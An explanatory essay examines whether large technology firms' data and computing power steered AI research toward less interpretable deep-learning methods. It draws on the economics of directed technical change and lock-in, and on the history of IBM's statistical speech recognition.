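# Did large firms' data and computing power steer AI toward less interpretable methods?

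## The claim and what it would take to show it

Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, which learn their internal features from data instead of having a designer specify them. It has dominated artificial intelligence (AI) research since the early 2010s and underlies today's chatbots, image generators and translation systems, but people find it hard to follow how such systems work. Some scholars trace its dominance to the large technology firms that gained most from it. These firms already had the data and computing power it requires, and in these scholars' view, more transparent methods lost out for reasons other than merit.

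The evidence supports part of the claim. University researchers with modest equipment produced the results that first persuaded the field to adopt deep learning, so it is hard to credit large firms with its rise. There is a stronger case that the firms' money, data and machines kept the field focused on deep learning afterwards, although most of the evidence is correlational. Many, but not all, of the methods that lost ground were easier to interpret, and nobody has shown that they would have matched deep learning at recognising images or handling language with the same investment.

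### One task in five styles

A junk-mail filter illustrates what "less interpretable" means. Symbolic AI, the leading approach from the 1950s to the 1980s, reasons with explicit rules and facts that people can read. A symbolic filter is a list of rules written by hand, such as "if the message asks for a password and the sender is not in the address book, move it to junk." When the filter discards a genuine email from the bank, the user can find the rule responsible and change it. But senders of junk mail change their wording, so somebody has to keep writing new rules.

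Statistical methods replace the typed rules with patterns that a program extracts from messages people have sorted. A decision tree, for example, is a sequence of yes-or-no questions. The program finds the question that best separates junk from genuine mail (does the message contain the word "prize"?), splits the sorted messages by the answer, and repeats the search within each group. Anyone can trace a new message from the first question to its classification as junk or genuine.

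A Bayesian network is a diagram of factors joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each factor. The smallest example has one arrow, from "junk" to "contains the word prize". Suppose 40% of mail is junk, and the word appears in 20% of junk and 1% of genuine mail. Then 80 junk messages and 6 genuine ones in every 1,000 contain the word, so a message with the word has an 80/86, or about 93%, chance of being junk. A person can see what each of these numbers means and dispute it.

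A support vector machine treats each message as a point in a space with one dimension per word, and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between junk and genuine messages. If the boundary is flat, each word has a single weight, so a reader can see how strongly "prize" counts towards junk. Many support vector machines use curved boundaries, which can't be read as a list of word weights.

A deep-learning filter turns the words into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. During training, backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the errors, and the program adjusts all the weights slightly, repeating this many thousands of times. Nobody chooses what the numbers in the middle layers stand for. A large network has millions or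 billions of weights, and its owner could inspect them all without learning why the filter sent a particular letter to junk.

A second program may highlight the words that seem to have affected the result, but the highlighting only approximates how the filter works. A model is interpretable in the strict sense if a person can follow how it actually works without such an approximation. The typed rules and the small tree qualify, the deep network does not, and the support vector machine may, depending on its boundary. Size also matters, because a person could follow a tree with ten thousand questions only in principle.

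### Who makes the claim

The claim's best-known advocate is Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and now president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) argues that the advances of the previous decade "were not due to fundamental scientific breakthroughs in AI techniques" but came primarily from data and compute concentrated in a few large corporations. Academics need these resources to study modern AI, Whittaker reasoned, so the companies gain influence over the direction of the technology and over the universities that might scrutinise it. Whittaker called this influence "capture" and compared it with the US military's hold on science during the Cold War. A trade-press summary, Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, lists some of the ties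 between companies and research institutions: companies sponsor doctoral programmes and keep offices at universities, and Amazon worked with the National Science Foundation, a US government funder of research, to define "fairness".

Whittaker put the historical half of the argument more bluntly in 2024, when accepting the Helmut Schmidt Future Prize. The magazine HOLO quotes her calling the AI craze "a result of a toxic surveillance business model". In the speech, which a NewsBlur user reposted in full, she dated the techniques behind the celebrated 2012 image-recognition result to the late 1980s and said that what had changed since then was the supply of data and computing power.

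Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews, archives and publication counts. They argue that deep learning took over "not because of any major intellectual advancement" but because it benefited as no other method did from large datasets and advances in computing. They also emphasize the role of the benchmark, a shared task, dataset and score that researchers use to rank methods. Once accuracy on benchmarks became the main measure of progress, researchers could give up explainability for accuracy with little penalty.

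Koch and Peterson's thesis concerns deep learning's need for a great deal of data and computing power, and Whittaker's adds that corporations owned them. Deep learning could have needed both without needing large firms to supply them, since graphics chips were sold to video game players and a university can assemble a dataset. Whittaker's main subject is corporate power, so the comparison of interpretability comes from Koch and Peterson. They describe decision trees and Bayesian networks as explainable "white box" algorithms, and rate large-scale deep learning as less explainable than the methods popular a decade before.

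### The argument in five premises

The argument below includes steps missing from the original version. In it, an incumbent is a large firm that already has data, computing power and customers when a new method arrives.

1. Incumbents held unusual amounts of data and compute.
2. Those holdings made data-hungry methods pay best for them.
3. Their choices moved the whole field.
4. The methods they favoured are less interpretable than the methods that lost ground.
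5. The alternatives would have performed comparably with similar investment.

The premise that large firms hold unusual amounts of data and computing power is hardly controversial as a description of the present. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art general-purpose model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and estimates that such costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how the advantage accumulates as computing power improves models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure. But the argument depends on who held the data and computing power around 2012, and today's concentration could as easily be a result of deep learning's success as a cause of it.

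Some leading developers were not incumbents, which complicates the claim. Shah (2025), in *The steep cost of capture*, a blog response to Whittaker's article, points to OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral and observes that frontier models evidently do not require decades of proprietary data. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* partly answers this objection by showing that such developers depend on the cloud companies' machines. Microsoft's early deal gave OpenAI computing at a fraction of its cost, in return for billions of dollars in cloud commitments and a share of future revenue. This dependence supports the argument about computing power but does much less to support the one about data.

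The premise about what paid best rests on complementary assets, which are things a firm owns that make an invention worth more to it. A company with billions of search records gains more from a method that keeps improving with extra examples than from one that levels off after ten thousand. The OECD essay *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* describes large firms investing in deep-learning techniques that complement their data and infrastructure, and their applications in search, content filtering and advertising.

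One firm's preference does not by itself redirect everyone else, so the premise about the whole field has to be shown separately. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) borrows a three-step pattern from the economics of technology. First, a powerful but flawed design gains momentum among researchers, investors and policymakers. Then the range of ideas under study shrinks. Later, people regret the choice when its full drawbacks emerge. The danger is lock-in, where a technology stays dominant because so much has been built around it, whatever its merits against alternatives. The paper's example is the car, where the combustion engine beat steam and electricity.

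Whether the favoured methods are less interpretable depends on which displaced methods they are compared with. Koch and Peterson recount that statistical methods beat rule-based ones in US government speech-recognition contests in the late 1980s, before Google or Facebook existed. Today's large platforms therefore did not displace symbolic AI, and at most they helped keep it from returning. The methods that deep learning displaced in the 2010s were mainly statistical.

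The argument depends most on the premise about comparable performance, which has the least direct support. Koch and Peterson themselves write that other families of models could not exploit graphics chips or larger datasets to the same extent. If so, spending more on running those models would have improved them little. A defender of the premise therefore has to mean investment in years of research that might have produced versions able to use the extra resources. The history of neural networks makes this somewhat plausible. Klinger and colleagues quote the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum, who recalls that backpropagation was for decades "cool math" with few results, until computers and engineering caught up, and who hopes the same will happen with his own work.

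However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports no mature or even nascent alternative that appears close to competitive with current methods. The observation is fair, but it does not show whether the alternatives are inferior or have lacked resources for a decade. Whether methods count as "comparable" also depends on values. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that preferring one type of model means accepting its prerequisites, and that deep learning's need for compute and large datasets favours the centralisation of power. Someone who considers that a drawback will judge the methods differently from someone who looks only at accuracy.

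If all five premises hold, present AI systems are opaque because of who funded the research, not because capable systems have to be opaque. Redirecting money, data and compute could then produce architectures that make a model's goals, reasoning or limits easier to inspect, verify or control, with little loss of performance. Such architectures would help with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

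That conclusion depends mainly on the last two premises, on interpretability and comparable performance. The three about firms answer the objection that if more readable methods were just as good, someone would have built them. If more readable methods perform worse, the firms may have steered the field as alleged, but toward the better technology. Safety researchers would then have to accept weaker systems or work with existing networks, for instance through mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the computations a trained network performs from its internal parts.

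### Rise or entrenchment

Much of the literature conflates two claims about when large firms' resources mattered, either of which could be true without the other. The origin claim is that those resources caused deep learning to become the dominant approach. The entrenchment claim is that they kept the field on deep learning after it had become dominant, and deprived alternatives of support. Whittaker's 2024 speech comes closest to making only the origin claim.

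More recent statements mostly concern entrenchment. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2025) describes a self-reinforcing norm in which reviewers ask for large experiments, most university laboratories can't afford them, and the laboratories turn to industry for access. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, in an interview excerpted in the institute's *What if Tech Execs Don't Really Need All These Data Centers?*, says it is no coincidence that the industry "locked into this large-scale AI paradigm" while cloud companies dominated the laboratories.

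Neither version requires a conspiracy, because a cautious manager with a large data centre would choose to add data and computation anyway. Koch and Peterson quote an anonymous principal scientist at Apple who sees this as the path of least resistance. The improvement may shrink, the scientist says, "but at least you are guaranteed", whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable.

### What would count as evidence

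The order of events bears most directly on the origin version. That version is stronger if firms' datasets, machines or staff contributed to the early successes, and weaker if university groups achieved them with public data and shop-bought hardware before the firms invested. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes ImageNet, the image collection used for the 2012 result, as an academic project that strained its leader's research budget. A defender could argue that firms helped indirectly, for example through the growth of the commercial web, where researchers gather pictures. That claim is easier to sustain, but it concerns the internet in general rather than incumbents' choices.

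The timing of events is much weaker evidence about entrenchment. Corporate investment and the share of research on deep learning both grew after 2012, but both would have grown if deep learning simply worked better. Career incentives could also narrow a field without any influence from large firms. Koch and Peterson point out that when a top benchmark score is what gets a paper noticed, the safest course for a researcher is to improve the current best method slightly.

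Evidence would implicate the firms if it showed that researchers who depend on them narrowed their work more than similar researchers who do not, and changed direction after the money or the job arrived, not before. A simple comparison of industry with academia proves little because firms hire people who already work on deep learning. The OECD essay acknowledges that the publication study it summarises could not establish causes. It would also support the claim if researchers kept using deep learning on problems where methods that need fewer resources do as well. Small medical datasets and tables of business records are good places to check for this. If alternatives had ample public or private funding for years and still fell behind, that would weaken the entrenchment version of the claim.

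The natural test of comparable performance is to give each method the same data, compute and tuning effort. A single score is not enough to judge the results. Koch and Peterson describe the learning curve, an older kind of plot that shows accuracy against the number of training examples and that accuracy-only tables have largely replaced. If a readable method's curve keeps pace with deep learning's as examples accumulate, the premise gains support. If it flattens early, the readable method's advantage is confined to small problems. Even a fair test is limited, because it compares methods as they are now, after years in which one received most of the engineering, while the premise concerns what the others might have become.

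Sudden changes in the price of data or computing power could help get around some of these difficulties. Suppose a privacy law suddenly makes personal data more expensive, for reasons unrelated to the merits of any algorithm. If access to data steers the choice of method, firms affected by the law should shift towards methods that need less data, and similar firms elsewhere should not. If the affected firms don't shift, that would count against the premise about which methods are most profitable. A fall in chip prices would allow a similar test for computing power.

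Ahmed and Wahed used a design of this kind in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020). They treated deep learning's rise in 2012 as an unanticipated shock and used generalised synthetic control to estimate how participation in AI conferences would have developed without it. They attribute the gap between that estimate and actual participation to the shock. However, they study how deep learning affected the standing of firms and universities, whereas in the origin version, firms influence deep learning. If the rise was a surprise, firms could hardly have planned it, though their resources might still have caused it.

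## Why inventors favour some methods over others: the economic theory

Large firms could have steered AI only if they expected a better return from methods that need a great deal of data and computing power than from other methods. In the economic theory of directed technical change, profit incentives determine which kinds of technology people invent, as well as how much they invent. The theory gives good reason to expect cheap data and computing to shift research towards methods like deep learning. In its basic form, it does not address whether it matters who owns the data and the computers.

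### Price and market size

The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when labour or some other input becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. American wages in the late twentieth century seemed to need a different explanation. The supply of college graduates grew unusually fast in the late 1960s and the 1970s. Their pay advantage over other workers fell at first, as expected, but then rose sharply even though graduates were more plentiful than before.

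Acemoglu (1998), in *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?*, traced the recovery to the choices of inventors. Many inventions cost a lot to develop and little to reproduce, so their profit depends on how many people can use them. More graduates meant a bigger market for tools that suit graduates, so inventors made more of them, which raised graduates' productivity and pay. Until those tools arrived, the extra supply of graduates held their pay down. On this account, new technologies complement skilled workers "by design". Earlier inventions such as the spinning jenny and the assembly line had replaced skilled workers.

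*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) sets out the general framework, in which two opposing forces influence which of any two inputs inventors design tools for. The price effect favours the scarce input, because goods that depend on it are expensive, so a tool for making them is worth more. The market size effect favours the abundant input, because there is more of it to use the tool with.

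To apply this to AI, we can treat data and computing power as one input and expert labour as the other. Expert labour here means the people who write rules, choose which features of a problem a program should use, and check its reasoning. An inventor can improve methods that rely mainly on data, for instance by finding a faster way to train a network, or methods that rely mainly on expertise, for instance by designing a better language for writing rules. The division is crude, since deep networks need skilled engineers too.

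When data becomes abundant, the market size effect encourages inventors to develop methods that use a lot of it. The price effect discourages them, because whatever data can produce becomes cheap and expertise becomes the scarce input. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when their relative cost changes by 1%. If σ is above 1, users can replace one input with the other fairly easily, so prices move little and the market size effect is stronger. If σ is below 1, neither input is much use without the other, so the price of the scarce one rises steeply and the price effect is stronger.

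### Deriving the result

Let F be the amount of data and compute relative to expert labour, and T the level of data-hungry technology relative to expertise-hungry technology. The derivation below follows Hémous and Olsen (2021), *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, but leaves out the constants for research costs and the strength of demand, which affect the answer but not its exponent.

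The profit from a new tool is proportional to the amount of input it works with, so the market size effect multiplies the relative profit from data-hungry tools by F.

More input and better tools both raise output, so the effective supply on the data side, relative to the expertise side, is T × F. A larger relative supply lowers the relative price, and this price effect multiplies the inventor's relative profit by (T × F)^(−1/σ).

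Putting the two together:

relative profit = F × (T × F)^(−1/σ) = F^((σ−1)/σ) × T^(−1/σ)

Inventors move to whichever side pays better, and they stop when neither does, which is when relative profit equals 1. Solving for T gives

T = F^(σ−1)

So relative technology varies with relative abundance raised to the power σ−1. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu 2023), a lecture to the American Economic Association, generalised the 2002 framework. The lecture's main equation has the same exponent when past discoveries in a field don't make later ones in that field easier.

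Suppose the two technologies start at the same level, and data and compute then become ten times more abundant relative to expert labour, so that F rises from 1 to 10.

| σ | Market size effect | Price effect at first | Relative profit at first | Relative technology in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 10 | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 0.32 |
| 1.5 | × 10 | × 0.22 | × 2.2 | × 3.2 |
| 3 | × 10 | × 0.46 | × 4.6 | × 100 |

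Depending on σ, the same large increase in data can cut data-intensive technology to a third of its former relative level or raise it a hundredfold. At σ = 1 the two forces cancel and the relative level doesn't change. The argument that cheap data favoured deep learning therefore requires σ to be above 1, and the size of the effect depends heavily on how far above.

None of these papers estimates σ for data and compute against expert labour. Acemoglu reported in 1998 that practically all estimates of σ for workers with more and less education fell between 1 and 2. In AI, σ could be above or below 1 depending on the task. With enough labelled photographs, a program can learn features that an expert would otherwise have to design, which suggests a σ above 1. Scans of a rare disease are of little use until a specialist has labelled them, so σ may well be below 1 for that task.

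Both patterns occur in the history of technology. In the 2023 lecture, Acemoglu cites Walker Hanlon's work on the American Civil War, when a naval blockade cut British mills off from the cotton that suited their spinning machines. The mills switched to other varieties, mainly Indian. Research followed the available input, as inventors produced a burst of spinning machinery for those varieties but no similar burst in weaving. After the Dust Bowl of the 1930s, by contrast, Jacob Moscona found that American agricultural research shifted towards the crops that soil erosion had damaged most, which is what the theory predicts if the price effect is stronger.

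When σ = 0.5, research moves towards methods that rely on expertise, but the new tools ease the shortage of expertise and so make data more valuable relative to it. Acemoglu showed that technology always favours the abundant input in this sense, whatever σ is, so owners of data should benefit in either case. The long-run column in the table is still the relevant one for which methods researchers develop.

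### When an early lead persists

The model so far assumes that a lead in technology does not affect how easy further discovery is. In practice researchers build on earlier work, so the 2023 lecture adds a parameter, δ (delta), for how much past advances in a field make further advances there easier. This changes the exponent from σ−1 to (σ−1)/(1−δσ).

When σ is 1.5 and δ is 0, a tenfold increase in an input's relative abundance raises relative technology about 3.2-fold. If δ is 0.5 instead, the exponent is 2 and the increase is a hundredfold. Once δσ exceeds 1, which happens at σ = 1.5 when δ passes two-thirds, the formula stops applying because the two technologies no longer have a stable balance. The economy then drifts from almost any starting point into lock-in, a state in which only one of the technologies advances.

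Because δ is always below 1 in the model, inputs with σ below 1 can never lock in. Close substitutes can, because customers abandon the technology that falls behind, and improving it then pays badly. Hémous and Olsen give the example of a component for a solar panel, which has a much smaller market than a component for a fossil-fuel power station as long as fossil fuel dominates. In the climate model they review, a temporary subsidy or tax can permanently redirect research if the technologies are close enough substitutes. Growth is slower while the neglected technology catches up, and delaying the policy widens the gap it has to close.

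In these models, the number of scientists is fixed, so every researcher who joins one side leaves the other. AI research, by contrast, has grown enormously, so a method's share of the field could shrink while more people than ever worked on it. In a footnote to the 1998 paper, Acemoglu accepts that major inventions probably come from basic science and owe little to profit. The theory needs only that profit influences how people develop them afterwards. It therefore fits the claim that large firms' data and computing power entrenched less interpretable methods much better than the claim that they gave rise to those methods.

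### Lock-in through users

The best-known model of lock-in, from W. Brian Arthur's 1989 article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, includes adopters but no researchers. People choose between two technologies, A and B, one after another in random order. Some prefer A and others prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose that people who prefer B initially value it 2 points above A, and that every earlier adopter adds 0.1 points to a technology's value. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, every later adopter chooses A, even those who initially preferred B. A chance run of early adopters who prefer A can produce such a lead, so the winner need not be the technology that would have served everyone best.

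Arthur assumed that no firm owns or promotes either technology. The result therefore supports the idea that a field can get stuck, but not the idea that large firms keep it there. It also depends on returns continuing to rise as adoption spreads. If the benefit from each additional adopter levels off early enough, both technologies can survive.

Paul David's 1985 article *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* gave the standard example. Typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout, and retraining was costly. David argued that the later Dvorak keyboard was faster, citing US Navy experiments in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reexamined the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's study was badly controlled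 and noted that August Dvorak, who held the patent on the rival layout, was the Navy's expert on such matters at the time. A later government study found no case for retraining. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that QWERTY was about as good as Dvorak, so the market had made no costly mistake.

Their reply shows that a claim of harmful lock-in must establish more than persistence and switching costs, which are easy to document. It must also show that people could have adopted a better alternative and that the benefits would have justified the cost of switching. Researchers could at least compare typists on the two keyboards, but nobody can test the version of an interpretable AI method that another decade of investment might have produced.

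### Crowding among researchers

Arthur's users look only at the present, whereas inventors try to anticipate the market. Acemoglu (2012), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, found that research can be too uniform even when inventors look ahead. A scientist divides time between improving a product already on sale, such as petrol cars, and one that people will want only later, such as electric cars. An improvement to the petrol car earns money at once, but one to the electric car earns nothing until demand arrives, and by then somebody else may well have improved on it again without owing the first inventor a royalty.

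In a numerical example of the model, the chance of improving a product is the square root of the share of time spent on it, and an improvement raises quality by 20%. There is an even chance that demand will switch to the future product in the next period, and an even chance that a rival will overtake the work before then. A scientist who cares only about profit would spend about 4% of the time on the future product, while a planner who also counted the benefit to later inventors would choose about 11%. If the chance of a rival overtaking the work rises to 90%, the scientist's share falls to about 0.2%, while the planner's rises slightly, to 12%.

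Work on tomorrow's technology is therefore especially unprofitable in a fast-moving field. In Acemoglu's model, diversity among researchers counteracts this, because some disagree with the market about the future or simply prefer to work on unfashionable things. If customers or regulators will one day insist on AI systems that people can follow, interpretable methods are in the same position as the electric car. But the model assumes that demand may change. If that is unlikely enough, concentrating on the current technology is not a mistake.

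*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) presents a model in which researchers crowd into the most rewarding problems and tackle them too soon. An earlier draft (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2017) attributes this to the absence of property rights over unsolved problems. In a simplified example, without the timing that is central to their model, one problem is worth 100 and another 30, and ten teams each choose one to work on. All teams on a problem have an equal chance of solving it first. Eight teams will choose the first problem, for an expected 12.5 each, and two the second, for 15 each. A team that switched from the second problem to the first would expect only 11.1. Because a single team could solve either problem, most of what each team expects to win comes at the expense of the others.

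In this model, teams crowd into problems that are valuable to society as well as to themselves. Deep learning could therefore attract too many researchers and still be the best method available. The harm would be duplicated effort and neglected opportunities elsewhere, which is much less serious than having picked the wrong technology.

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, identify two problems with how firms choose projects. Firms race towards easy projects even when these are less valuable, and they take on hard ones when they can keep a larger share of the value. The first problem resembles the habit of adding more data and computation because the improvement is nearly certain. The second matters to the argument about large firms because the share an inventor can keep may depend on what else the inventor owns. Patents and prizes may not correct either problem, since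 they reward inventions without taking account of what inventors could have made instead.

### How large the distortions might be

Most of these models show that the market can favour the wrong technologies, but not by how much. Acemoglu tried to estimate the size of this error in the 2023 lecture by focusing on two causes that economists can measure. One is externalities, the costs or benefits that fall on people outside the sale. The other is differences in markups, the amounts by which prices exceed the cost of production. A higher markup makes a technology more profitable to invent even if it does no more good.

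The model compares the ratio of two technologies that the market produces with the ratio that would be best for society. It raises any difference in their externalities or markups to the power σ/(1−δσ), where σ measures how easily one technology substitutes for the other and δ measures how strongly innovation builds on past work. Higher values of either magnify the difference. Acemoglu puts automation's external cost at 7% of its benefit, based on the pay workers lose when machines displace them. With σ at 1.69 and δ at 0.23, the exponent is about 2.8. Raising 0.93 to that power gives 0.82, so the best ratio of automation to other technology for society is 18% below the market's.

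| Field | What research overproduces | Measured cause | σ | δ | Best ratio as a share of the market's | Loss of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Automation, over tools that make workers more productive | Pay lost by displaced workers | 1.69 | 0.23 | 0.82 | About 1% |
| Health care | Cures, over prevention | Higher markups on cures | 1.10 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 5–6% of health-care consumption |
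| Energy | Fossil-fuel technology, over clean technology | Carbon damage within the US | 2.73 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 2–3% |

The behavioural estimates behind the table come from patents in 66 countries for automation, medical articles on 279 diseases for health care, and 3,412 firms' car patents for energy, with cars standing in for the whole sector. In health care, the markup over cost is 46% for firms that specialise in prevention and 170% for firms that specialise in cures.

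These figures are rough, and Acemoglu calls the evidence suggestive. A second estimate for energy gives 0.57 instead of 0.44, and counting climate damage worldwide brings the best level of fossil-fuel research almost to zero. For automation, one estimate for rich countries only gives 0.34. The estimates all point in the same direction, largely because of the starting assumptions about which technology does the uncounted harm.

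Acemoglu made no such estimate for AI methods. It would require a value for the harm that opaque systems do to people who neither sell nor buy them, such as applicants who cannot find out why a program rejected them. It would also require comparing markups on products that rely on large amounts of data with markups on other products. In the lecture, Acemoglu suspects that researchers may have prioritised automation and "mass-scale data collection" because they followed one another's visions, but he leaves open whether such a bias exists.

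### Abundance and ownership

The formula T = F^(σ−1) does not depend on who owns the data and compute. F is the total amount of both relative to expert labour, so it is the same whether one company holds all the data or ten thousand universities hold equal shares. The inventor of a better training method can sell it to anyone who has data to train on.

Cheap graphics chips and a web full of text and pictures raise F for everybody. If σ is above 1, they could have tilted research towards deep learning even without any giant technology firms. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the phrase "the hardware lottery" for ideas winning because they suit the available machines, which is a similar advantage that no firm owns. A strong correlation between the supply of data and the rise of deep learning would therefore fit the theory of directed technical change very well but provide almost no evidence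 about corporate power.

Concentrated ownership could weaken the incentive to invent. If one firm holds all the data, an outside inventor has only one possible customer, which can bargain the price down. Concentrated ownership would therefore strengthen the pull towards data-hungry methods only if some further condition held.

Complementary assets, such as a search firm's records of past queries, are the usual explanation proposed for why inventors favour some methods over others. David Teece's 1986 article *Profiting from Technological Innovation* argued that when an invention is easy to copy, much of the profit goes to whoever owns the factories, sales networks or other assets needed to exploit it. Teece's examples include the British company EMI, which developed the medical CT scanner but lost the market to competitors better able to sell and service the machines.

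Suppose a new training method would add a tenth of a cent to the value of each search query and would cost $1 million to develop. A firm that handles 10 billion queries a year would gain $10 million a year, while one that handles 10 million would gain $10,000. Only the large firm has reason to develop the method for its own use. But if inventions were easy to sell, a small laboratory could develop it and license it to the large firm for, say, $5 million. Owning the queries would then affect who profits, but not which methods are invented. It affects the direction of research only when ideas are hard to sell, perhaps because others can copy them freely or because buyers cannot judge an idea before seeing it.

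AI research plausibly meets this condition, because much of it appears in public papers and a patent on a general technique is hard to enforce. The owner of a large dataset can profit from a published method even if its inventor earns nothing from it, so the owner has a reason to fund methods that need such data. This is a version of Bryan and Lemus's point that firms are drawn to work whose value they can keep. A method that lets a small team of experts do equally well with a thousand examples gives the owner no special advantage, because it would be worth as much to a rival without such data.

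Market power affects the direction of research through markups. In the 2023 model, the seller of a technology earns the markup, and a higher markup draws more research towards that technology. If dominance in search or advertising lets a firm charge more for services that rely on data, the firm will put more research into those services. Higher prices also reduce use, which shrinks the market for the next improvement, but under fairly weak conditions research still increases. Acemoglu also mentions defensive innovation, which incumbents use to stop rivals from gaining ground. A technique that works only at a scale rivals can't reach would help incumbents do this.

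This explains why a large firm might prefer methods that need a lot of data for its own work. It can shift the whole field only if its research is a large part of the total or changes what is easy for others to study. Free software for training networks might do the latter by making each further paper on deep learning easier to produce. The size of the effect then depends heavily on path dependence. With σ at 1.5, a 10% advantage in profitability raises relative technology by about 15% if there is no path dependence (δ = 0) and by 77% if δ is 0.5. A modest push from a few firms could thus have had large effects, but so could a modest push from cheap video-game chips, and the formula can't distinguish the two. Separating them requires a change in costs that affects only some firms, such as the change in data costs caused by a European privacy law.

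Even a complete account along these lines would concern how much data a method needs, which is a different property from how hard it is to interpret. A program can learn a decision tree from millions of records, and a small neural network trained on a few thousand is still hard to interpret. If firms steered research towards methods that need a lot of data, they steered it away from interpretable ones only to the extent that methods needing more data are also harder to interpret.

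### Whether anyone can judge the direction, or change it

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, argue that markets do poorly when technological paradigms compete, because researchers and companies follow whichever is ahead, "even if an alternative could be more productive". They are concerned with how AI is used, and argue that too much effort goes into replacing workers and too little into creating new tasks for them, such as helping teachers adapt lessons to individual pupils. They extend the argument to AI methods only to the extent that different approaches are competing paradigms, and they concede that nobody knows whether investment is going to the right type of AI.

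Other economists think this ignorance is reason enough for governments not to steer technology. *AI*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, notes that Theodore Maiman, who invented the laser, described it in 1964 as "a solution seeking a problem". If inventors can't foresee the uses of their own work, officials are unlikely to do better. The essay's main example is the automatic telephone switch, which put many American women out of work as operators and pushed others into lower-paid jobs. A government weighing the benefits at the time might have blocked it, and with it a step towards digital telecommunications. The essay recommends helping displaced workers instead. It also warns of regulatory capture, in which the largest AI companies, because they know most about the technology, may shape the rules in ways that keep competitors out.

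The economist Joshua Gans accepts that the direction of technology is a choice and has made a similar case himself. But in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, a review of a book by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, Gans disputes the claim that the choice is going wrong. He rejects the assumptions that AI brings only small productivity gains and that the firms adopting it think mainly of the short term. He cites productivity gains of up to 50% among programmers using an AI assistant, and argues that because reorganising a business around AI is hard, firms do it only where the gain is large. AI's progress since the review has made the first assumption even harder to defend. Gans was writing about automation, but his objection also applies to the choice of methods. If firms adopt deep learning mostly where it works much better, its popularity is some evidence of its merit, though weaker evidence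 about the methods firms never had the chance to adopt.

Acemoglu grants that governments might choose worse than markets do. In the 2023 lecture he therefore measures only externalities and markups, which officials could in principle correct without knowing which technology will succeed. He leaves out research fads and coordination failures because it is hard to establish objectively whether an untried approach would have done better. In the 2012 paper he adds that even if more variety would have brought better results in several past cases, this does not prove that it was the better choice given what was known at the time.

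If opaque AI systems impose costs on outsiders, those costs can be measured, and a government could act on them without judging which algorithms are better. The claim that interpretable methods would have matched deep learning with the same investment is a judgement about an untried approach. Economic theory allows that it could be true, but the evidence has to come from studying the methods themselves.

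## Who held the data and computers when deep learning rose

Large firms made most of their expensive purchases and hires in deep learning after 2012, when a university group's neural network won an image-recognition contest so clearly that much of the field changed direction. This timing counts against the claim that large firms started the shift toward less interpretable methods. The best evidence for that claim comes from forty years earlier, when IBM helped turn speech research towards data and computing power.

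### IBM and the statistics of speech

Managers at IBM worried around 1971 that computers would soon be powerful enough for anything customers wanted, and that sales would dry up. Frederick Jelinek recalled in a 2009 lecture, *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, that somebody suggested speech recognition because it would need so much computing. IBM started a speech group in early 1972, and Jelinek, an information theorist on leave from Cornell University, soon took it over. *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, gives a slightly different motive. Cheaper minicomputers were competing with IBM's mainframes, and speech recognition might become a new market for large machines.

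Other American researchers were moving towards explicit rules. J. R. Pierce, an influential research director at Bell Labs, had argued that a machine could not recognise speech without knowledge of language. From 1971, ARPA (the US defence research agency later renamed DARPA) paid universities and contractors to build systems with that knowledge.

Jelinek's group treated speech recognition as guessing a message from a noisy signal. Given a recorded sound A, the program looks for the sequence of words W with the largest value of

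P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying W would produce the sound A. The second is the probability that anyone would say W at all. "To" and "too" sound alike, so only the second factor can separate them. IBM's researchers estimated this second factor by counting three-word sequences in stored text. If "send it to" occurs 90 times and "send it too" 10 times, the program favours "to" by nine to one without a linguist having to write a rule about prepositions.

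Most possible three-word sequences never occur in the text. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion of them, so even 100 million words of text contain fewer than one in a thousand. A program that relied only on counts of these sequences would give every missing one a probability of zero and could never transcribe it. Jelinek's group avoided this by mixing in the counts for pairs and single words, but more text also helped.

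IBM had far more text than a university could get. The Brown Corpus, the standard academic collection, contained about a million words. According to Communications of the ACM, IBM had transcribed 100 million words of legal documents into machine-readable form while defending itself against antitrust actions. IBM also used its office correspondence, and it had array processors, which perform fast arithmetic on long lists of numbers. *Real-Time, Isolated-Word, Speech Recognition System for Dictation Transcription* (1984) describes the resulting experimental system. Speakers had to pause between words, and the system typically recognised more than 94% of the words in its 5,000-word vocabulary.

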